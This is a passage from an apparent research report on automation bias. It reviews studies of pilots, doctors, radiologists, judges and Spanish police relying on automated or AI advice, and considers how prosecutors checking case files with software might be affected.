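People also tend to see computers as smarter than themselves and conform to them as they would to a superior, Skitka told Aviation Today. According to the article, a pilot who has not followed events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the equipment. A newly qualified prosecutor could easily feel the same about software the head office has approved.

Language models may strengthen this effect because they write confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a related experiment found that explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

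People also have limited attention. The joystick task in the flight experiment was continuous, so looking at a gauge took attention away from the target. It makes some sense to check the gauges less when an aid is monitoring them. Many researchers therefore believed that automation bias occurred only when people were doing several things at once.

The medical informatics researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the evidence in 2017 and found automation bias in some single tasks as well. They suggested that the important factor may be how complex the output is to verify, and that this complexity adds up across several tasks. A prosecutor can verify "no video attached" by looking in one folder, but verifying "the descriptions match" requires keeping the owner's statement, the waiter's statement and the officer's note in mind together. The prosecutor is therefore more likely to accept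 the tool's answer about the descriptions.

People often feel less responsible and make less effort when they share a task with a group, and they may treat a computer as another member of the group. In the flight experiment, students who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. The link was strongest for following wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the students answered the questions about responsibility after the session, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

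If people over-trust automated advice because they share responsibility with the computer, adding another person may not help. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both partners were responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed as many silent events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do, much as a real co-pilot has other duties. In England, the supervisors, gatekeepers and triage staff who see a file before the prosecutor also have other duties.

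People learn to trust a tool that keeps being right. Each time they check its output and find no mistakes, the next check seems less worthwhile. This is a reasonable lesson to draw from experience, so it is hard to argue people out of it.

Researchers have not established how much each of these mechanisms contributes. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt examined how often automation bias occurs and what strengthens or weakens it. In 2017, Lyell and colleagues still considered it unclear which proposed causes were real and under what circumstances.

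### Complacency and anchoring

Automation bias is often discussed together with automation complacency, which means monitoring an automatic process less closely than it needs, and so noticing its failures late or never. Researchers studied complacency mainly in people supervising a machine, and automation bias mainly in people making decisions with its advice. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that the two overlap, because in both cases people give less attention to information that would have exposed the fault.

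Automation bias and complacency overlap most in omission errors, which can happen when someone stops checking a tool that has always been right. Commission errors fit complacency less well, since the person has acted on specific advice.

Wu and Lin observed anchoring, the pull of a first number, among Shanghai prosecutors. A colleague who remarks that a case looks 90% certain can cause it, just as software can. Anchoring can also affect someone who checks everything. A prosecutor who sees "Identification evidence: weak" and then reads every statement may still end up closer to "weak" than one who read the statements first.

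People anchor strongly on numbers because numbers look precise. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* discusses software that labels an essay as, for example, 87% AI-written. Teachers may know the software is fallible, but they see the figure before they assess the essay.

Designing the software so that prosecutors open the evidence should reduce complacency, but may do little to stop them from anchoring on advice they have already seen.

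### When the prescribing software stayed silent

The closest clinical parallel to a completeness check is software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Lyell and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each case contained one real error, such as a medicine that interacts badly with another. An independent pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal and five serious.

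Each student worked on three cases without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. In the faulty cases, the software missed the real error and raised a false alert about a safe medicine. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

| Software | Cases in which students missed the real error | Cases in which students withheld a particular safe medicine |
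|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Real error not flagged, safe medicine flagged | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a lot, since unaided students missed almost half the errors. But when the software failed to flag an error, the students using it were much worse at finding it than students who had no software. Telling them to check the reference did not prevent this.

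The missing alert may not fully explain why students missed the problem. Every faulty case also contained a false alert, and a student who had dealt with it may have assumed that nothing else was wrong and stopped looking. The experiment can't separate the effect of the missing alert from that of the false one. A similar problem can arise with case files, where a tool that correctly reports two missing forms may lead a prosecutor to think that those are the only gaps.

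These figures also allow a rough estimate of how good such a tool has to be. If it flags a share s of the errors, the share that people miss is:

Missed = 0.083 × s + 0.778 × (1 − s)

With a tool that flagged 90% of the errors, people would miss about 15% of them, compared with 49% without the tool. About half of the missed errors would be ones the tool had not flagged. People would miss as many errors with a tool that flagged about 41% as with no tool, so even a mediocre tool could reduce the number missed. This assumes that people respond to every tool as these students did, which is doubtful, because people probably check less when a tool has a better record.

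General practitioners make commission errors too. In an earlier experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which Lyell and colleagues summarise, some chose the right drug for a patient, then changed their answer after seeing wrong advice.

Automated suggestions can also make people less likely to add what the software missed. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts marked passages in documents, some starting from software suggestions and some without them. They were fairly good at correcting the suggestions' labels. But the typical expert with suggestions marked only 58% of the important passages that the software had not suggested, compared with 74% for the typical expert without suggestions. The experts with suggestions believed the suggestions had the opposite effect on them.

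An incomplete checklist could likewise make a prosecutor less likely to ask about a second camera across the road.

### Radiologists and doctors given wrong advice

Experience reduces over-trust in automated advice, but less than most professionals would hope. In a 2023 experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

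| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The table compares correct advice with wrong advice, so some of the gap exists because correct advice helped. A radiologist working alone might have scored in between. The researchers also invented the AI's ratings and made 30% of them wrong, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate.

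Newer trials use language models, which give reasons as well as ratings. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

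About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, so if those errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. The doctors had both the training and the freedom to ignore the advice, the two protections that offices most often rely on.

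This trial also had no group working without advice. *AI Consilium* and other reviews describe trials that had one, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below what people achieved alone. Wrong advice was also worse than none for the prescribing students.

The effect also appears with real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

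### What 2,784 people did with wrong suggestions

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which is backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an unusually large experiment on automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to decide whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, so they controlled every error.

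Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's suggestions, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The extra work made people less willing to disagree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Those who had to type let more errors through, which is the result Beck and colleagues emphasise in their summary, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the two groups were about equally accurate in a fuller statistical analysis.

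Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, a far higher rate than any working tool would have. In an office, if nearly all suggestions were right, people who rarely disagreed with them would look more accurate, even though they would accept more of the few wrong ones.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than those who viewed AI favourably, and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. This does little harm when more than half of the suggestions are wrong, but it could do a lot with a tool that is right 97% of the time, so an office should hesitate before recruiting sceptics to check its files.

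Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply a definition to detect. In a case file, a prosecutor would probably notice a wrong exhibit number, but might accept a tick beside "note comparing descriptions" when the note only records that the officer had read the descriptions.

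Surprisingly, participants whose first three suggestions were all wrong relied on the later ones about as much as those whose first three were all right. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% also made no meaningful difference. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind, and the bonus was only £0.75.

### Experience, time and workload

Professional experience usually reduces automation bias, though by varying amounts. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Each person made an identification and then saw an AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets.

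Some researchers think that the early experiments exaggerated the problem by testing people who had no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies with strong automation bias had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of it, or none. This gives some hope that prosecutors, who know the law and answer for their decisions, are less susceptible. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and the wrong ratings affected them badly.

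Results on time pressure are mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, a figure that can determine whether a sample is suitable for further tests. AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Under time pressure, that rate did not change, but the resulting errors were larger. Too little data remained after filtering for a formal test, so the findings on time pressure are only tentative.

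The evidence on whether workload increases over-trust is mixed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when they are handling several tasks at once, when they are near the end of a shift and when the system has usually been reliable. In the prescribing experiment, however, neither interruptions nor longer cases increased automation bias. Lyell and colleagues suspect that the longer cases were not much harder, since the students missed almost half of the errors even in the short ones. The screen also showed the students where they had left off after an interruption, and a prosecutor called away to court may not have that help.

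Studies disagree partly because researchers calculate the rate of over-reliance differently. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice on 50 of 1,000 files. A prosecutor working alone would have judged 40 of those 50 correctly, but with the tool gets 14 of the 40 wrong. The rate is then 1.4% of all files, 28% of the files with wrong advice, or 35% of the files where the prosecutor would otherwise have been right. The 7% among the tumour experts is a share of all assessments, so it can't be compared with the radiologists' results, which cover only the images with wrong suggestions. A supplier that reports a low rate should have to state which files it counted.

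Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot interviewed real patients before they saw a doctor. The researchers compared notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help and could barely tell them apart, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. But even if the notes were similar on average, a few could contain mistakes that came from the chatbot, and a study of automation bias would need to find those.

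### Refusing good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model must have ignored or failed to obtain a good deal of useful advice.

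Later trials have found larger benefits for doctors. But according to *AI Consilium*, doctors with a model still did not reliably outperform the model alone, including in a 2026 trial that tested getting the AI's opinion both before and after the doctor's. In the West Point study, cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice but no more willing to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

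The same people can reject correct automated advice and accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, they did not adopt the model's answer in 35.7% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and they gave up their own answer in 35.4% of cases where they were right and it was wrong.

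Telling people to trust the tool less in general would therefore prevent some errors and cause others. Doctors and prosecutors need to be able to tell which advice is wrong. Citations they can check are the obvious aid, though the same study gives a reason to worry about them.

| Answers from the model | Doctor was wrong and adopted correct advice | Doctor was right and accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
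| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

Doctors accepted much more of the good advice when it came with a citation, but the increase was even larger for bad advice. Many seem to have taken the citation as a sign of quality and not read it closely enough to find the mistake. The questions with citations may have differed from those without, so the citations may not explain the whole gap.

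The law students in Los Angeles also had citations, and they corrected most of the Default Assistant's errors. This result is more encouraging, but they were mainly checking dates, names and sums of money, where a wrong passage is easier to recognise than in a medical argument.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but people become worse at noticing those that remain. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. One reason is that users may never see the tool fail.

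Suppose a completeness check gives one wrong result in every hundred files, and a prosecutor carefully checks every result for the first 50 files. The chance of finding no error at all is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If ten such prosecutors each checked 50 files, about six would find no errors. Those six would have good reason to believe the tool was perfect and checking it a waste of time. The other four would have found at least one error, but the six would never hear about it unless someone collected the findings. If the tool were wrong only once in a thousand files, nine or ten of the prosecutors would find no errors.

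Over-trust may be worst when the software misses an item. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

Prosecutors can miss fewer defective files with a better tool even if it makes them much less vigilant, so keeping staff alert is not in itself a reason to choose a worse one. Suppose 100 files are defective and prosecutors act on every correct flag. If the tool flags 80 of the files and the prosecutors find half of the rest, they miss ten. If a better tool flags 95 and the prosecutors find only one of the other five, they miss four.

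But those four files are unlikely to be a random selection. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people who review a machine's suggestions make more systematic errors than people who work alone, whose errors are more scattered. A tired prosecutor may overlook a video from the wrong hour, and a colleague may catch the next one. If the software doesn't check when videos were recorded, it will pass every such video from every police force that uses it, and prosecutors who have stopped opening videos will rely on all of them when bringing charges.

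## How judges, prosecutors and police respond to scores

American judges and Spanish police officers have worked for years with software that predicts who will miss a court date, commit another offence or attack the same victim again. Researchers have studied these tools in real cases, where a bad decision could put someone in jail or leave a victim unprotected. The results are less alarming than those from studies in flight simulators and hospitals, but scholars disagree about how reassuring they are.

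### Two views of the human decision-maker

In a 2024 article, the legal scholar Ruschemeier and her collaborator Hondrich argue that the law relies on assumptions about how people make decisions that psychology contradicts. Legal systems treat a decision as either fully automated or human, and rely on people to keep human decisions fair and sound. If people tend to follow the machine, that protection does little in practice.

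Ruschemeier pointed out in a conference paper, *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023), that the law covered fully automated decisions but not machine suggestions that a person adopts. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed this gap under the GDPR.

This argument holds even if people don't defer to the machine often. A human reviewer matters most when the machine is wrong, and that is when the pilots and radiologists did worst. A signature from someone who did not check can do harm, because it may exempt the decision from the stricter rules for automated decisions.

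According to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), until recently researchers had studied automation bias in aviation and other fields, but not in public administration. Their findings may not apply to judges, because a judge deciding bail has more time than a pilot responding to an engine warning, and usually has firm opinions about bail.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole and found that the scores had changed judges' decisions modestly at most. Judges often overrode the scores, and the studies gave no sign that judges were using them as a substitute for thinking. Even members of the public in a laboratory experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

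Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically for their review and that nearly all the studies come from the United States. The word "modest" is also partly subjective. One analysis they cite pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of all defendants had been jailed before the tools were introduced, about 39% would be jailed afterwards. But more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias, so the figure is weak evidence of any effect and the randomised trials deserve more weight.

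### The trial in Wisconsin

Both trials described here tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use shortly after an arrest. It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court, be arrested again or be arrested for violence. Local rules then turn the ratings into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail (money a defendant must pay to get out of jail before trial).

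In a Wisconsin trial, researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges received the PSA. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges who received the recommendation followed it about 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it, either in releasing people who went on to reoffend or in being too strict with people who would not have.

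The recommendations were less accurate than the judges' own decisions and included cash bail too often. The trial is good evidence against simply adopting them.

The result is weaker evidence against occasional deference. The main outcomes had rates of around 30%, and with two groups of equal size, chance alone could easily move such a rate by four percentage points. A small amount of over-reliance could therefore go unnoticed. Judges might also have accepted some wrong advice and some right advice, so the two effects cancelled out in the averages.

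### What judges in Utah did with and without the score

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a larger trial in four Utah counties, counting only each defendant's first arrest during the study. The researchers randomly chose which defendants' PSAs the judge would see, but the software calculated a recommendation for everyone. Comparing the two groups can therefore show how much of judges' agreement with the score came from seeing it.

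The judges worked without hearings or arguments, much as a prosecutor reviews a case file. Each judge logged into an online system and read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and any criminal history the judge chose to look up.

Imai and colleagues publish the results as shares of all the cases in each group. The score recommended release without cash bail and the judge agreed in 13.3% of cases without the PSA and 18.0% with it. The judge imposed cash bail against that recommendation in 52.7% and 46.1%. To find how often judges agreed when the score favoured release, one has to divide by those cases alone:

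Without seeing the score: 13.3 ÷ (13.3 + 52.7) ≈ 20%

After seeing the score: 18.0 ÷ (18.0 + 46.1) ≈ 28%

The same method gives the other rates.

| The score's recommendation | Judges agreed without seeing it | Judges agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Against release without cash bail | 85% | 84% |
| All cases | 42% | 48% |

Of every 100 defendants whose scores favoured release, judges would have released about 20 without seeing the score. Seeing it led them to release eight more, and the other 72 still had to pay bail. With more than 3,000 such cases in each group, the difference is far too large to be due to chance, but judges still went against the score in most of these cases.

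Some of the eight may reflect new information rather than deference. The PSA report also lists the past events behind each rating, so a judge may have learned something about the defendant's record that a quick search had missed. A judge who changes a decision because of a relevant fact is using the tool properly.

The results also do not show whether the extra releases were mistakes. Among defendants whom the score favoured releasing, the published rates imply that police arrested or cited about 13.2% for a new offence within two years when the judge had not seen the score, and 14.0% when the judge had. This difference could easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw figures cannot show which decisions were correct, because nobody can observe what a defendant held on bail would have done if released.

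### Why agreement is not the same as reliance

The second row of the table covers cases in which the score advised against release without cash bail. Judges who saw the score made the decision it advised 84% of the time, while judges who never saw it did so 85% of the time because they were strict. An auditor who had only the first figure might wrongly conclude that judges were following the score.

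Agreement rates are even less informative when a tool is accurate. Suppose a completeness check marks 1,000 items as present, and 30 of those marks are wrong. In one office, prosecutors open every document and reject all 30, so they agree with the tool 97% of the time. In another, prosecutors accept every mark without opening any documents, so they agree 100% of the time. The rates differ by only three percentage points, although the second office has caught none of the errors.

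A low rate of agreement with the software doesn't prove that prosecutors are judging independently either. They might reject many correct flags out of irritation and still accept most of the items the software wrongly ticks as complete. To measure over-reliance, an office has to know when the advice was wrong and how people would have judged the same cases without it.

An average agreement rate can also hide differences in how carefully officials review different people's cases. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) distinguishes automation bias from selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs. An official who accepts harsh advice about one group but questions it about another might have an unremarkable overall agreement rate.

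### When judges overrule the score

Sentencing in Virginia gives some reason to suspect such a pattern. In 2003, the state introduced a risk tool to identify offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from its advice were related to the offender's age, marital status, job and race. Where departures were related to race, they tended towards longer sentences for Black offenders. People who freely override a tool can therefore still make the outcome less fair.

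Stevenson and Doleac also found that the tool's influence faded over time, which counts against the theory that people check a machine's output less as they get used to it. One possible explanation is that judges rarely learn whether a risk score was right, so they may rely on the tool less as its novelty wears off. A judge may never hear what happened to the offender, and an offender in prison has no chance to prove a high score wrong.

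Whether an override helps depends on what prompted it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm. To find out why, they collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, and these helped predict the better judges' decisions. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct before trial.

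Both groups of judges used information the algorithm lacked, but only one group chose information that mattered. The sample was only 62 judges, so the details may not hold elsewhere. For a file-checking tool, the comparison suggests examining the reasons for overrides before counting them. For example, knowing that the recording is in another folder is a good reason to dismiss a flag, unlike a belief that the police station is always careful.

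Relying too little on an algorithm can also do harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which an algorithm's release decisions could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. The judges had given too much weight to the current charge, so they were too lenient with risky defendants accused of something minor and too strict with safe defendants accused of something serious. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the algorithm, which the real judges in Utah did not.

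### The Spanish police and the 95% figure

The main evidence of heavy reliance on scores comes from VioGén, a system that Spanish police have used since 2007 to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the woman's situation and the man, and the software assigns a risk level. The level determines which protective measures the police must take, from occasional contact to close surveillance.

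The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the police accepted the software's rating about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, gives the same figure and takes it from a 2014 thesis. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also attributes it to a 2014 study, and Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* (2026) takes it from Eticas. The newspaper article does not explain how it arrived at its figure. All four sources may therefore rely on one measurement that is more than ten years old.

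It is still the best figure available, and Sanz Gallardo bases a serious argument on it. An officer sees a single label such as "low risk", which looks more precise than the messy account behind it. Accepting the label triggers a set of police measures already tied to it, while changing it takes effort and a reason. Sanz Gallardo argues that officers with a heavy workload therefore end up adopting the suggestion as their decision. Wu and Lin's observation that Shanghai prosecutors found it hard to depart from a suggested sentence is consistent with this.

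But the 95% figure doesn't measure how often officers set aside their own judgement, because the rules allowed them to raise the level but not lower it. If officers thought the level was too low in five cases out of 100 and too high in ten, they could change only the five. The records would then show 95% acceptance, even though officers had disagreed with the software in 15 cases.

Officers' opinions also go into the rating before they see it. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, interviewed two policewomen, who said that nearly every item on the form requires the officer's assessment, for example of whether a man's jealousy is extreme. An officer who thinks a man is dangerous will probably tick more of the boxes that raise the level, so if she then accepts the result, she may be agreeing with her own earlier opinion.

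Accepting a low rating is also usually correct. Martínez Garay reanalyses an earlier test with 407 cases. Of the 211 women the software had rated as facing no appreciable risk, three reported new violence within three months. An officer who always accepted that rating would have been right about the other 208, as far as the records show. The records include only violence that women reported, and the number of new reports in the whole sample rose from 20 to 49 over six months.

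The three wrong ratings matter most, and some errors of this kind have been fatal. The Star reports that dozens of women were murdered after the software had rated their risk as low or absent. This is partly because most women in the system have low ratings, about 85% of them in late 2024. A conference poster by Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues shows that the rate of murders per case was much higher at the higher risk levels. The deaths do not show whether an officer working without the software would have seen the danger.

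### What changed in VioGén-2

The police have used a new version since October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, 2025), and a new protocol followed in the summer of 2025. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, 2025), which contains that protocol, sets four levels: low, medium, high and extreme. The old "no appreciable risk" label is gone, so officers can no longer accept it by mistake.

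Officers must try to check the woman's account against other sources and mark as few answers as possible "not known". They must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours and a low-risk case within 60 or 90 days, depending on whether court measures are in force. Sanz Gallardo considers the reforms an attempt to give officers more room for judgement. However, officers can still only raise the risk level, and each level still carries compulsory measures. The 95% figure describes the old version and may not hold for the new one.

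The one-way rule makes sense for police protection, where an unnecessary patrol does far less harm than a missed threat. The rule would be dangerous if a court used the same rating to jail people. Martínez Garay and colleagues illustrate this with the system's special alert for potentially lethal cases. In 2024, about 11,000 cases carried the alert in an average month. They estimate that the alert could identify at best 13 of the women murdered each year after reporting violence. If judges detained the man in every case with the alert, they would jail about 846 men for each murder they might prevent.

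### Prosecutors who receive a score

Prosecutors also read these ratings. The police include VioGén-2's report on each initial assessment in the file for the judge and the prosecutor. Martínez Garay found no sign that courts were automatically detaining suspects on the basis of the old system's ratings, but thinks courts are likely to use ratings more in future.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and courts review some of the decisions that follow. RisCanvi is fairly good at identifying inmates who pose little risk but much worse at identifying dangerous ones, so many inmates with a high rating would not commit another violent offence. Martínez Garay reports that prosecutors tend to give high and medium ratings great weight without considering this weakness. This assessment is based on interviews and court rulings, without a count of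 cases or a comparison with prosecutors who lacked the rating, but most of the research does not cover prosecutors at all.

A prosecutor's reliance on a tool can also influence the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail in which judges said they considered many factors but appeared to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. If judges still behave this way anywhere, a tool that sways the prosecutor can affect the outcome even if the judge never sees the tool's output.

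### Would prosecutors treat a tick like a risk score?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges did not over-rely on predictions about people, but they left out tools that retrieve, draft or classify legal documents. The research on judges therefore does not show how people will respond to completeness checks.

Judges already have an opinion when they see a risk score. Utah's judges had their own views on who should pay bail and mostly kept them. A prosecutor has no prior opinion on whether a case file contains a particular video. When the software marks an item "present", that looks like a fact, and questioning it can seem pointless. Prosecutors may therefore check these results less than judges check risk scores, and accept them more often when they are wrong. None of the court studies tested this hypothesis.

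Some experiments in other fields support it. The medical students who prescribed with faulty software missed more errors than those with no software, and a missing drug alert resembles a clean file check more than a bail recommendation does. However, the law students who used the Default Assistant corrected most of its mistakes, although they knew they were taking part in a study.

Ruschemeier and Hondrich's theory also gives reason to doubt the hypothesis. Their project poster, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem*, links automation bias to how complex an output is to verify and how able the user is to verify it. A strength in one cannot make up for a weakness in the other. Even an experienced judge cannot verify on the day of a bail decision that a defendant will reoffend, but anyone can open a case file and check whether a document is missing. By this reasoning,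 a simple completeness check should cause less automation bias than a risk score.

Both ideas could be right. Prosecutors might easily catch a wrong tick if they looked, but hardly ever look. Whether they catch an error would then depend on the message, although ticks that take seconds to verify look the same on the screen as ticks that take much longer. A rating such as "identification evidence: weak" is more like a bail score, because an experienced prosecutor will have their own view of the evidence and may resist the rating.

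The decline in risk scores' influence on Virginia judges may not carry over to completeness checks either. A judge rarely sees a risk score confirmed, but a prosecutor may see a completeness check proved right dozens of times a week, so prosecutors could come to rely on the checks more over the same length of time.

Automation bias is easier to study in case-file checks than in bail decisions, because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. With case files, researchers can check whether the right video was in the folder and count how many of the software's wrong ticks a prosecutor accepted.

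## Arranging the review so that the prosecutor still judges the file

An office can change the order of the work, the wording on the screen and the time allowed for each file, all of which affect whether a prosecutor opens a document that the software has ticked. Most experiments on these choices used students or members of the public, so applying their results to prosecutors is an informed guess.

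### What the prosecutor reads first

Many public-sector tools show their advice first and ask the official to confirm or change it. RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool, works this way. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that officials depart from its rating only 3.2% of the time. Agudo and colleagues compared this order with the reverse. They showed 150 people in Spain three short criminal cases with witness statements, plus an estimate of guilt that supposedly came from an AI. The estimate agreed with the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants saw the estimate before judging each case, and the other half judged first.

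| Share of participants who were correct | Judged first | Saw the estimate first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, estimate wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement in both cases with a correct estimate | 35% | 63% |
| Response to the wrong estimate, when asked to confirm or change it | 43% | 34% |

In the top two rows, the people who judged first had not yet seen the estimate, so those rows measure how much it shifts people's judgments in either direction. The last row is the one that matters to an office, and its nine-point difference could easily be chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong estimate and only 32 were right afterwards. Only ten adopted the estimate, but the other 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt.

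In *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts also moved their initial estimates towards the AI's figure, by about half the distance on average and further under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) gives a more hopeful example from emergency medicine. Participants reversed only two of the 31 correct decisions they had made before a wrong recommendation appeared. But in 26 other decisions, they had already chosen the wrong answer, and the recommendation confirmed it.

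Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. Those who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's figure were the most accurate. Judging first therefore probably helps a little. It also leaves a record of what the prosecutor thought without the tool, which an office needs to measure over-reliance.

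Some help should still come early. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, four professors gave about 100 law students a sequence of legal tasks. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early on to draw together the legal sources did better later, even without it. The researchers had not expected this, and in a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) they attributed the gain to a better understanding of the sources.

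A case-file tool can help the prosecutor find documents from the start, but it should show its results on essential evidence only after the prosecutor has looked at that evidence. It should show alerts about custody limits immediately and tell the police about missing documents before they submit the file. An officer's summary of a recording can anchor a prosecutor's judgment as easily as software can, so it makes sense for the prosecutor to watch the recording before reading the summary.

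### Making people stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a measure that interrupts a quick decision. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs in hospitals are older examples. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the correct ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to request the advice, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

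| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing measure |
|---|---|---|---|
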